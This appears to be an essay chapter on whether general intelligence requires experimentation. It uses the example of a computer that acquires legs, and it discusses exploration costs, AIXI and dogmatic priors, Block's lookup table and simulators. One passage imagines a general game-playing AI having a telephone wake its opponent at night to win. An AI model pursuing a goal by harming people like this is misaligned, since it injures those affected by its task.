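
Randomising a variable shows what it affects but hides what affects it, because the randomiser has replaced its usual causes. Suppose the computer randomises the hip motor's current and the swaying does not respond. Either swaying causes current or the two are unrelated. They are correlated in the month's log, so swaying causes current. This result and what follows assume that there are no hidden common causes, such as lorries. Every pair of variables therefore needs two tests. One must randomise one variable and leave the other alone. The other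 test can either reverse these roles or leave both variables alone.

With sixteen variables, such as eight currents and eight joint angles, fifteen experiments are enough if the experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time. In general, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables when N is greater than two. If the experimenter can randomise any number at once, five are enough for sixteen variables. The experimenter can number the variables in binary from 0000 to 1111, then randomise every variable whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, every variable whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on for four experiments. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the experimenter randomises one of them and observes the other. Variable 1111 is randomised in all four experiments, so a fifth study, with no intervention, is used to observe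 what normally affects it. For N variables, the total is log₂(N) + 1, rounded down. If the battery could drive only four variables at a time, the total for sixteen variables would be seven.

No plan can guarantee an answer with fewer studies. In the worst case, every variable is linked to every other and no colliders reveal which way the links run. Watching is then one of the five studies, and watching again adds nothing because the result already assumes perfect data.

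The bounds assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no biased samples. Legs that balance break the assumption of no feedback, since the tilt changes the motor command and the command changes the tilt. When there may be hidden common causes, Eberhardt and colleagues only conjecture that N experiments on one variable each, or about 2 log₂(N) experiments on many variables at once, would be enough. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed, as it did in the wiring problem, where the computer had only the pairing and the directions left to find.

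### When a trial is worth its price

None of these counts includes the output a machine loses while it runs a trial. Suppose a computer produces 1 unit of output a day if it stays put. Trying the legs takes five days, during which it produces nothing, and has a 0.2 chance of doubling its daily output from then on. If the trial fails, output returns to 1 unit a day.

Over a horizon of H days, staying put yields H. Trying the legs yields, on average,

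(H − 5) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 1.2 × (H − 5),

which exceeds H only if H is greater than 30. With twenty days left, the trial brings in 18 units on average against 20, so the computer should leave its legs alone. With a hundred days left, it brings in 114 against 100.

If the trial also has a probability d of destroying the machine, whether or not the legs would have been useful, the average yield falls to (1 − d) × 1.2 × (H − 5). A 5 percent risk raises the necessary horizon to about 41 days, a 10 percent risk to 67.5, and a 15 percent risk to 255. Once d reaches 1/6, (1 − d) × 1.2 is at most 1, so the trial lowers the average yield however long the machine would otherwise last. A longer horizon can make up for the lost working days, but it can't offset the risk of destruction because it also increases the amount of work that would be lost.

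More generally, suppose a trial takes c days and raises expected output by a fraction g, here 0.2. Without danger, the trial is worthwhile if H > c(1 + g)/g. If d is at least g/(1 + g), it isn't worthwhile over any horizon. Twitching one motor for a moment has a tiny c and, on a clear floor, a tiny d, so a system can start with it even when the expected gain is small. A leap towards the window has a much larger d, so it needs a larger expected gain to be worthwhile.

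The theory of learning agents usually replaces the fixed horizon with a discount, so that a reward t days away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. Trying the legs is worthwhile if γ^5 × 1.2 > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.964. An agent with γ at that threshold weighs the future roughly as if it had 28 days ahead of it.

### An ideal agent that never tries its legs

In these sums somebody had already supplied the figure of 0.2. The mathematician Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that has to produce such figures for itself in any environment a computer program could simulate. AIXI starts with a prior over all of these environments. In the standard version, environment ν gets the weight

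w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI revises the weights by Bayes's rule after every observation and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could run it, since the calculation is not computable, but it represents what reasoning could achieve without limits on time or memory. It has no separate drive to explore, and it tries something new only when the expected gain justifies the cost.

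Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would in the long run act optimally on average in every such environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that the key to Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and that the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

A computer with an unlucky prior may never try its legs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior", which can hold an agent to any computable policy. Suppose the policy is to keep the legs still, all values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is any ordinary prior. An environment called "hell" behaves just as ξ predicts while the legs stay still, but gives zero reward forever once they move. The dogmatic prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, for some small ε.

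As long as the legs stay still, hell and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights. Hell keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ keeps ε/(1 + ε). Moving the legs is worth nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.048 when ε = 0.05. The agent therefore keeps still even if it expects only 6 percent of the maximum reward for doing so. It would try the legs only if it expected almost no reward from staying in the corner, perhaps when the battery was nearly flat.

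Unlike a prior of zero, the dogmatic prior gives every computable environment some weight, so moving a knee once would refute the agent's belief that moving leads to hell, but the agent never moves it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, note that a Bayesian agent can fail to find the best behaviour even when it considers only finitely many deterministic environments and gives weight to all of them.

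Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but they know of no accepted test for a natural one. They also describe an exception, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and grows steadily more farsighted. The Bayesian policy then approaches the best possible one. Even a dogmatic agent's predictions about the course it actually follows become accurate, but if it stays in the corner, it may learn nothing about the window.

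The dogmatic agent is an awkward case for the argument about general intelligence. It has all the machinery for learning by experiment, so it satisfies the conclusion, yet it would leave a working pair of legs unused. The ability to experiment is of little use without a prior that sometimes makes a trial look worthwhile. One remedy is a rule that favours exploration. Sunehag and Hutter use optimism, in which the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its observations still allow. An optimistic computer would try its legs because they might double its output, and it would drop that hypothesis once the evidence ruled it out. Sunehag and Hutter prove that this rule leads to optimal behaviour in the long run for any finite class of environments.

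### Exploring enough to succeed everywhere

With infinitely many environments, it is harder to say how much exploration is enough. Lattimore and Hutter define two standards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the value it achieves and the best value possible from its current position shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average of that gap over its lifetime shrinks to zero, so it can keep making bad mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

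They prove that no agent with a deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments, for any computable discount. To see why, suppose the computer always earns 1/2 for keeping still and 0 for moving its legs. Call a stretch of movement long if it carries a quarter of the weight of the discounted future. A strongly optimal agent must give up long stretches after some time T, because each one loses a fixed share of the value. Now take a second environment that is identical except that one long stretch of movement after T unlocks a reward of 1 for every later movement. The agent never makes that stretch, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it keeps earning at most 1/2 when at least 3/4 was available.

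The weak standard is also hard to meet. No computable deterministic policy meets it, and for some agents that become more farsighted as they age, no deterministic policy does, computable or not.

An agent can get round the proof by exploring at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that does this, and explores more often when it expects to learn more. It meets the strong standard in all computable environments, provided that it does not grow ever more farsighted. An agent that explores with probability 1/t on day t explores less and less often but never stops for good, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. So nobody can build an environment around a stretch of movement that the agent will never try.

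Exploring enough to be strongly optimal is dangerous for a machine that can break. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a strongly optimal agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose the agent has thrown itself down the stairs n times and gained nothing. There is a computable environment, identical up to that point, in which the next fall brings the maximum reward forever. To be optimal there too, the agent must eventually throw itself down the stairs again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying it, it survives a hundred attempts with probability 0.37 and five hundred with probability 0.007. In the limit, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or loses access to anything that could destroy it, which they call incapacitation. A slightly milder version of this result holds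 for weakly optimal agents.

The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, a condition called No Heaven. An agent that had such a course available could safely stop exploring. "Incapacitated" is also a rather broad label. A machine bolted to the floor can no longer fall downstairs and has clearly lost an ability, but a machine whose owner has fitted a stair gate might also meet the formal definition. Cohen and colleagues concede that, depending on how one defines destruction, it might become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity.

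Many proofs about learning agents avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was. Nobody can assume this of a computer at the top of a staircase, because a fall could wreck it. The standards for judging these agents are also oddly lenient. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that has walked into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, and so would the wrecked computer, because no policy could do better from there.

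The result is a reason for premise 1 to say "many" rather than "all". Where traps exist, a system built to succeed eventually in all unforeseen situations will in the end wreck or cripple itself. One of the three 2020 co-authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. Few people would call him less intelligent for not trying, and a definition of general intelligence should not either.

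An agent can be right to stop experimenting. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 1/2. A second button either never gives a reward or gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that the second button will never give a reward and 25 percent likely that it already does. With a discount of 0.9 per step, testing the second button once at the start has an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tests it at step 100 and again gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward has dropped to 1 in 103. A further test is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent is right to give up and, unlike the dogmatic agent, has evidence for its caution.

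Cohen and colleagues suggest a different goal for dangerous environments. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor, who might be human, choose its action. It does this less and less over time, and they prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is modest, and the agent's safety depends on the mentor knowing which actions to avoid. Such a mentor may be hard to find for legs that nobody foresaw.

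### Does growing generality need open-ended exploration?

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, defend a conclusion close to the one drawn from the case of the legs. They define general intelligence by comparing systems on a set of tasks, rather than absolutely. System X is more general than system Y if X reaches a passing standard on more of the tasks and does at least as well as Y on the other tasks that Y passes. A payroll computer that learns to walk and still does payroll as well as before becomes more general. They call a system that keeps becoming more general an increasingly general intelligence, and claim that such a system arises if and only if open-ended exploration drives it.

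They argue that a fixed dataset is always incomplete, because there is no end of facts about the world, and that it goes out of date as the world changes. Their example is a virtual assistant that books taxis and buys products for its users. If its makers trained it only once, on a fixed collection of conversations, it would soon lack information about new products and recent events. Training by trial and error in a simulator has the same weakness, because a simulator can provide only the kinds of experience its designers built into it. They propose an inner loop that trains the system on the data or simulator at hand, and an outer loop that keeps searching for new data and tasks, ideally at the edge of what the system can already do.

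The point about data is strong, and it fits the payroll computer well, since no dataset collected before the legs arrived could contain their wiring. The "only if" is weaker. Jiang and colleagues support it by observing that a system that explores less thoroughly can't be expected to acquire more capabilities than one that explores more. Like the four premises, this shows that exploration helps, but not that it is necessary. A system might also keep improving for a long time by working out the consequences of what it already has, as a mathematician does with a fixed set of axioms.

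Their definition does not guarantee their further claim that an increasingly general intelligence will in time become more general than any system that isn't one. Suppose X masters a new game every week but never learns chess, while Y plays only chess. X never counts as more general than Y because it never matches Y at chess.

Their paper uses "exploration" to cover more than the kind of experimentation involved in the case of the legs. They ask what data "the system designer (or the system itself)" should collect next, so engineers who gather fresh conversations for the assistant every month would be exploring on its behalf. If that counts, their thesis is compatible with a system that never tries anything, as long as somebody else keeps exploring and giving it the results. They also objected that the leading language models of 2022 were built for generality without exploration, but developers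 have since put language models into unfamiliar games that the models have to explore.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the reliance on simulators mainly to the fact that gathering experience in the real world is expensive and dangerous. Their programme therefore faces the problem of traps, mistakes from which a learner cannot recover. In a simulator, the computer can fall downstairs a thousand times and start again. But somebody has to write the simulator, and nobody would have written one for legs that appeared unexpectedly. The computer would have to make its first trials on the real floor, where it would do well to begin with small movements, away from the stairs.

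## What can take the place of experiment

The computer at the top of the stairs has good reason to look for a way to learn about its legs without falling. It could read a manual, rely on instinct, look up a stored answer, reason from what it can see, or practise in a simulator. If one of these always worked, either premise 2 would be false because the computer would already have the facts, or premise 3 would be false because it could get them without trying anything.

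### Manuals and their readers

The easiest substitute is a manual, such as the six-byte wiring diagram. Somebody often had to discover a manual's contents by trial, which is the usual objection to this substitute. Advice to shift the weight before lifting a foot, for example, probably rests on many falls by earlier machines. But the person who soldered the wires knows the wiring because she chose it, so not every fact in a manual comes from a trial.

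Even where the reply is true, it supports the argument less than it seems to. Suppose a factory fits a hundred computers with identical legs. One spends a week learning to walk by trial and error, then sends its results to the other ninety-nine, which walk on their first day. Those ninety-nine did not experiment, and the argument is about what each generally intelligent system must be able to do. The reply is stronger when every machine is different. If a worker wired each one by hand and kept no notes, the others could not use the first machine's results to work out their own wiring.

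A system must also be able to connect a manual's words with its own signals. To follow "Straighten the left knee as the casing tips forward", it must identify the left knee's sensor and recognise tipping forward in its readings. A second manual could explain those terms, but only by using others, so the system must already understand some of them. Manuals also contain mistakes. If a wiring diagram gives each motor's direction correctly nine times in ten, all twelve directions will be right only 28 percent of the time. The system could find the errors by moving each motor slightly, but it would then be learning by experiment.

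Instruction also differs from remote control. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), points out that a two-way radio gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, though the radio can't produce them itself. If a technician watched the legs through a camera and sent every motor command, the walk to the window would likewise be evidence of the technician's intelligence. A computer that reads general advice and works out how to apply it to its own legs deserves more credit for the walk.

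### What a foal is born with

A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, after far less practice than a human infant needs. Evolution supplied most of the skill, because horses whose nervous systems suited their legs left more offspring. Evolution works by a kind of trial and error, so a defender of premise 3 might say that the foal's ancestors did the experimenting.

That stretches the word too far. A mutation is not an act that anyone performs to find something out, and the skill did not come from any one horse's experience. If we treat the whole lineage as the system that learned, then the lineage has adapted to its legs, but hardly anyone thinks a lineage of horses is generally intelligent. Instinct is therefore an exception to premise 3, because an animal can have a skill that neither it nor anyone else learned by experiment.

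The exception covers only bodies like those of the animal's ancestors. If evolution counts as the foal's maker, legs that fit the foal's instincts are not an unforeseen situation. Adapting an instinct to a new body takes generations. Suppose a manufacturer builds a huge number of computers, each with a built-in guess about the wiring of the same twelve motors, then keeps the half that walk best and copies them exactly. The share with the right guess can at most double in each generation, so it needs about 41 generations to get from one in two trillion to nearly all. Mutation or mixing the designs could speed this up, but neither would help the first computer to acquire legs.

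### A table with every answer in it

Block mainly argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever comes. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour with one party always responding sensibly. The list is finite because there are only finitely many strings of letters that people can type in that time. When an interrogator types sentence A, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster," because programmers had thought of all its clever replies.

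Block extended the idea to a robot. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver pictures made of black and white dots, and only finitely many such pictures exist. In principle, programmers could therefore list every sequence of sensations the robot might have in a given time and store a sensible action for each.

Such a robot could presumably cope with new legs without having a general method for learning, but it would still have to try them. Suppose two robots have the same table and the same history. A positive number bends the first one's knee and straightens the second one's, and both need to bend it. The table has one entry for that history, so both robots send the same command, and it is wrong for one of them. A table that works for both must first give a small test command, then have different entries for a falling and a rising knee angle. However large the table is, the robot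 has to act, observe the result and choose its next command accordingly.

It is harder to say whether the robot learns. The table never changes, but the robot has to keep a record of its place in it, and that record affects everything it does afterwards. This may satisfy premise 4, which requires only that a system retain and use its results. But the robot has no way of working out a response from those results. Block assumed that the builders of a truly intelligent machine would give it mechanisms for learning and solving problems. He argued that its intelligence would then be its own, just as a person's is, whatever the parents contributed.

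The table would also be enormous. Take the legs with six motors, and let each joint report only bending, straightening or no movement, which gives 3^6 = 729 possible readings at each moment. The table needs one entry for the first command, 729 for the second, 729^2 for the third, and so on. For n moments, that makes (729^n − 1)/728 entries:

| Moments | Entries in the table |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 730 |
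| 3 | 532,171 |
| 10 | about 5.8 × 10^25 |

At ten readings a second, the last row covers only one second, not much longer than the machine takes to topple. Each entry needs about 10 bits to specify one of 729 commands, so a table covering that second would fill about 70 trillion one-terabyte drives. Whoever wrote the table could leave out readings that never occur, but only if they already knew how the legs behaved. A program that tests the motors one by one and stores the results would fit on a page.

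Block considered the same objection to his conversation machine. If an hour's test takes 100 sentences, with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each, there are 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only needed to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He added that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, because a tape the size of a head could then store unlimited information.

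The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, examined whether the laws of nature permit such a machine. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarizes his conclusion that, given how much information space-time can hold and transmit, a memorizing machine could pass only tests that last a few seconds or less.

The argument about the legs therefore involves two kinds of necessity. If premise 1 is only about behaviour, Block's robot shows that general machinery for learning is not logically necessary. Block also notes that the strings could, as a matter of logic, come into existence by themselves, so nobody need have worked out the entries. In practice, however, no machine could store a response to every history that new legs might produce, so it would have to compute its responses from its results. A trial is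 necessary in a stricter sense, because no table can give both robots the right command as long as their histories are identical.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The two robots could avoid the trial if they could see how their knees were wired. *That Alien Message*, a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), is about how much a sufficiently intelligent observer could infer from a little evidence. Stars all over the sky begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and after about a month and a half they have spelled out 4,194,304 bits. The people of this Earth, whose average IQ is 140, treat the bits as a picture. After years of work, the two main remaining theories are that the picture is a projection from a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. A second picture arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits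 are enough to favour the projection. People go on to infer much of the physics of the senders' universe without having touched anything in it.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence that reasoned by Bayes's rule and watched a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would consider Einstein's a hypothesis worth taking seriously.

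In theory, one more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 41 well-chosen bits would identify the wiring of the twelve motors, and a single picture in the story contains about a hundred thousand times as many. The basic laws of physics take far less space to write down than a photograph. Mathematicians can also develop the necessary tools before anyone has data that require them, as Riemann did with the geometry that Einstein later used. Inference must have some limit, but there is no reason to assume that it is near human performance.

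In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023), a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal works through the apple example frame by frame. The first frame rules out every world that could not have produced it. If the apple turns slightly before the second frame, points near its centre move further across the picture than points near its edge, while some patterns vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. From this an observer could infer a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame makes it possible to detect acceleration, and a few more make it likely that the acceleration is constant. After that, each new frame adds less information, and frame 2,001 adds almost none.

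But constant acceleration is a long way from Newton's law that all masses attract one another. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons.

In ten seconds, this force would move each apple a little over a nanometre. (The post gives about a tenth of that because it divides by the mass incorrectly.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. On a webcam, two apples fall side by side, which looks like evidence *against* mutual attraction to an observer who has never heard of the Earth. That observer could explain the fall in other ways. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert the same pull on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, with its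 centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture.

The video could not show how gravity weakens with distance, either. During a fall of one metre, the apple's acceleration rises by about three parts in ten million if gravity follows an inverse-square law, and by about five if it follows an inverse-cube law. To measure the attraction between two objects in a room, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from still smaller effects, including a slight drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun by less than a thousandth of a degree.

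Part of this dispute is about wording, since titotal attacks the claim that the superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly *likely*, but admits that Yudkowsky's sentence may mean only that it would think of the theory. Thinking of it would still be impressive. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a LessWrong discussion of machines that infer physical laws, one participant remarked that most of the mental work is done once an investigator has the right hypothesis in mind. That is plausible in physics, where the possible laws are endless, but it does not apply to the twelve motors. The computer can list all two trillion wirings before it has any data, and none is simpler than the rest, so the only difficulty is choosing between them.

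The number of bits in a picture is a poor guide to how much it helps with that choice. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. titotal observes that a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a cheap one if the room is dark and the lens cap is on. A webcam might replace all twelve trials if it lets the computer see the solder joints. But if an opaque casing hides them, the picture is the same whichever way the wires run, and no amount of intelligence can work out the wiring from it.

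The apple example supports premise 2 better than premise 3. Cavendish had to build an apparatus and put weights in it, but astronomers got their evidence from Mercury by watching it with good instruments for a very long time. The people in Yudkowsky's story still rely on experiments, though their intelligence lets them get much more out of each one. They read the aliens' physics papers, learn more from the experiments than the aliens had, and finally persuade an alien to mix some vials that arrive by post.

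### Do experiments limit research?

*Thinkism*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, is named after the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the literature and thinking hard, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Cells take days or months to respond to a treatment, however quickly the investigator thinks. Kelly therefore expects a machine more intelligent than people to speed up science without producing instant cures.

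He probably underestimates what is already in the literature. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites this delay in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as one reason to think that cleverer researchers would make such discoveries sooner. He also lists factors that limit progress once intelligence is plentiful, including the speed of the outside world and the lack of data. He says that intelligent agents have to interact with the world to learn, and that the world's pace limits in-context learning as well as training.

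How much this matters depends on how the experiments are arranged. Suppose a project takes 1,000 days: 100 days of thinking and nine consecutive 100-day experiments. A system that thinks a thousand times faster reduces the thinking to 0.1 days, but the project still takes 900.1 days. If better reasoning makes five of the experiments unnecessary, the project takes about 400 days. If none of the nine depends on another's result, they can all run at once, and the project takes about 100 days. Kelly's examples resemble the 900-day case. Amodei thinks that many of the most important discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, and that many more talented researchers could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold.

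Amodei expects AI to achieve this by designing experiments and carrying them out with laboratory robots or human assistants, not by analysing old data. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that nobody can be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to get round many of them over time, for example by finding tests on cells in a dish that replace tests on live animals. But a test on cells is still an experiment, and premise 3 does not specify how long a trial takes or how many a system needs. Even a very fast scientific revolution would be compatible with it, as long as somebody was still running trials.

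### Practising in a simulator

In a comment on Kelly's essay, one reader objected that biologists and economists already work with digital twins, detailed computer models of real things, and that experimenting on such a model *is* thinking. That seems right, but it also explains why a simulator cannot supply a missing fact. If its makers put in something false, its results may be false too.

Suppose the computer practises balancing in a simulator that treats it as a weight 0.5 metres above its ankles. It pushes back against every tilt in proportion to the tilt, with strength k, so the angle changes according to

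d²θ/dt² = (g/h − k)θ.

With h = 0.5, g/h is about 19.6, and a push of k = 21 is enough. After a nudge of one degree, the simulated machine sways gently and never falls. But if the real machine's weight sits 0.4 metres above its ankles, g/h is about 24.5, the push is too weak, and a tilt of one degree grows to ten in about 1.6 seconds. No number of simulated runs would reveal the mistake, because they all assume the wrong height, but a single real fall could.

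The computer could prepare for not knowing the height h by practising with many different heights, much as roboticists train robots on varied simulated bodies. If the motors are strong enough, a push of k = 40 works for any height above about 25 centimetres, so the computer may never need to measure h. This limits premise 2, because a system can act well without knowing a fact if one action is good enough whatever the fact is.

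The direction of the wiring is different, because no value of k works for both directions. If the computer has it backwards, every push adds to the tilt, and a stronger push makes the machine fall faster. A simulator that included both directions could show the computer that it has to find out which is real, and perhaps the least dangerous way to do so, but it could not supply the answer. Once a few real trials have settled the direction and the approximate height, the simulator can save the computer thousands of falls.

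### A narrower pair of premises

Premises 2 and 3 survive these objections in a more limited form:

- **Premise 2, revised:** In some unforeseen situations, a system cannot reliably act well without a fact that it neither has nor can derive.
- **Premise 3, revised:** If nobody supplies that fact, and everything the system could observe without acting would be the same either way, the system can get the fact only by trying something and observing the result.

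The word "reliably" is there because a blind guess is sometimes right. The revised premise 3 is almost true by definition, since it excludes every other source of the fact. The argument therefore depends mostly on the revised premise 2, and on whether any situations meet both conditions. The computer is in such a situation if its wiring is hidden, nobody kept notes, and its joints stay still until it sends a command. Having a good camera and exposed wires would rule this out, as would having a neighbour that got the same kind of legs a week earlier.

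## How general intelligence is told apart from domain-specific intelligence

Suppose two computers have identical legs and the same correct table of which motor moves which joint. One worked out the table by trial, while the other received it as six bytes and has no procedure for testing motors. Both can bend any knee on command, so an observer could not tell them apart. If a technician then swaps two wires, the first computer detects that an ankle moves when a knee should, runs its trials again and corrects the table. The second keeps moving the wrong joint until someone sends it a corrected table.

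The case of the legs is meant to distinguish a domain-specific system, which has a solution, from a general one, which can also acquire new solutions.

### Skills and the ability to acquire them

In a 2002 essay in The Kurzweil Library, Voss distinguishes generally intelligent systems by their ability to acquire, improve and appropriately apply knowledge and skills, more than by how much they already know. He says their learning must be autonomous, drawing on both the data they receive and their own exploration and experiments. It must also be directed towards goals, including new ones, and it must build on itself and adapt as goals and surroundings change.

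Autonomy matters to Voss because there is far more data than any system can process, so someone or something must choose what to look at. When engineers select and format the data in advance, he writes, the additional intelligence is in the engineers, not the software. If a technician told the computer to watch the left knee's angle and ignore the room's temperature, she would have done part of the learning for it. Voss also had commercial reasons, since he was building a prototype and hoped that such systems would free engineers from writing a new program for every application.

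The computer scientist Pei Wang notes in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that people use "intelligence" both for playing chess well and for being able to learn chess. The two usually go together in people, but many machines have only the first. Wang proposes calling the first "skill" or "expertise" and keeping "intelligence" for the general-purpose "meta-capability" by which a system gets its skills. He finds the same usage among animal researchers, who attribute inherited behaviour to instinct and learned behaviour to intelligence, however complex either may be. He adds that aliens might be bad at everything people do well, so investigators would have to check whether the aliens could adapt to a novel environment.

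Yudkowsky illustrates the distinction with bees, which are born able to build hives, and beavers, which have an instinct for building dams. A person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam reinforced inside with a honeycomb, though nobody is born with an instinct for building one. By this standard, a foal's first steps show skill but are little evidence of intelligence.

The distinction is less clear than these examples suggest, because a system can acquire solutions only by using a procedure it already has. The computer that tests its motors one by one already has a solution to the problem of finding out how motors are wired. For any system, we therefore have to ask both whether it learns at all and how wide a range of tasks its learning covers.

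### Two chess programs

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, found its moves by searching ahead rather than by storing an answer for every position. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which already makes 400 positions, and most games soon reach one that nobody has seen before. Deep Blue could deal with these unforeseen situations as long as they were chess positions. If its computer suddenly acquired legs, it would do nothing, because its inputs are positions and its outputs are moves.

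A domain-specific system would miss most ways of winning a chess match. Yudkowsky makes this point with AlphaGo, a program that played Go at a superhuman level. A general system with the same goal might learn that tired people play badly and arrange for a telephone to wake its opponent at night. AlphaGo could not have come up with that plan because it could plan only within the legal moves of Go.

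A program that learned chess by playing against itself is harder to classify. It tried moves, observed which ones led to wins and changed accordingly, so it did learn by experiment. But the finished program, like Deep Blue, makes no use of the legs. Its training procedure might be more useful, because an engineer could connect the joint readings to its inputs, the motor commands to its outputs and the charging current to its score, then start the training again.

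That could work, but slowly. If the procedure needs a million attempts, they take about 17 minutes at a thousand simulated chess games a second. On a real floor, at ten seconds per attempt, they take about 116 days, if the legs survive that many falls. The engineer would also have noticed the legs, decided what counts as an action and chosen the score. Most of the generality belongs to the engineer and the procedure together. The program itself learns in only one domain, like Oettinger's shopping program of 1951.

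### Watson and the thousandth task

Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had a broader range, and participants on LessWrong debated whether it was still narrow. One doubted it, because Watson already outperformed people in several unrelated areas and the list was growing. This participant suggested that Watson could be combined with self-driving car software to make a taxi that chatted with passengers, advised them on a suspicious skin lesion and evaluated their investments, and asked whether a hundred such tasks, or a thousand, would be enough for it to stop being narrow. Others replied that Watson could not plan for a novel problem, or even play the board game Parcheesi, until a person wrote a module for it. They granted that it was much less narrow than Deep Blue.

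A general intelligence can learn new tasks itself, while a domain-specific one needs engineers to add them, so counting the tasks a system can do doesn't tell us which kind it is. When the legs appear, the Watson of that debate might answer a question about how knees work, if its documents covered knees. But it could not find out which wire moved its own knee, so IBM's engineers would have to add a module. The sceptic still had a point about usefulness, because a system with a thousand modules, including one for controlling limbs, might reach the window long before a slow learner that started with no modules.

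### A committee with a dispatcher

If general intelligence is a collection of specialized abilities, engineers could combine many specialized systems and have a dispatcher choose among them. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong treats this as one of the strongest reasons to think that general intelligence is feasible, but he doubts that it would be easy. He sees the difficulties people have in working with computers as a hint of the problems in joining very different intelligences.

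In the comments, one participant pointed out that mathematicians already know a good way to combine the predictions of experts, the weighted majority algorithm. In its simplest form, N specialists answer yes or no, and the dispatcher follows the weighted vote. Each specialist starts with a weight of 1 and loses half its weight whenever it is wrong. Whenever the dispatcher is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M errors by the dispatcher, the total is at most N × (3/4)^M. A specialist that has been wrong m times still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which cannot exceed the total. Therefore

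M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N).

The dispatcher can only find competence that its specialists already have. With a hundred specialists, one of which never errs, it makes at most 16 mistakes, however long it runs. But if the questions are about the new legs and the best specialist does no better than chance, with 500 errors in 1,000 answers, the bound is about 1,221 mistakes. That is more than the number of answers, so the bound guarantees nothing.

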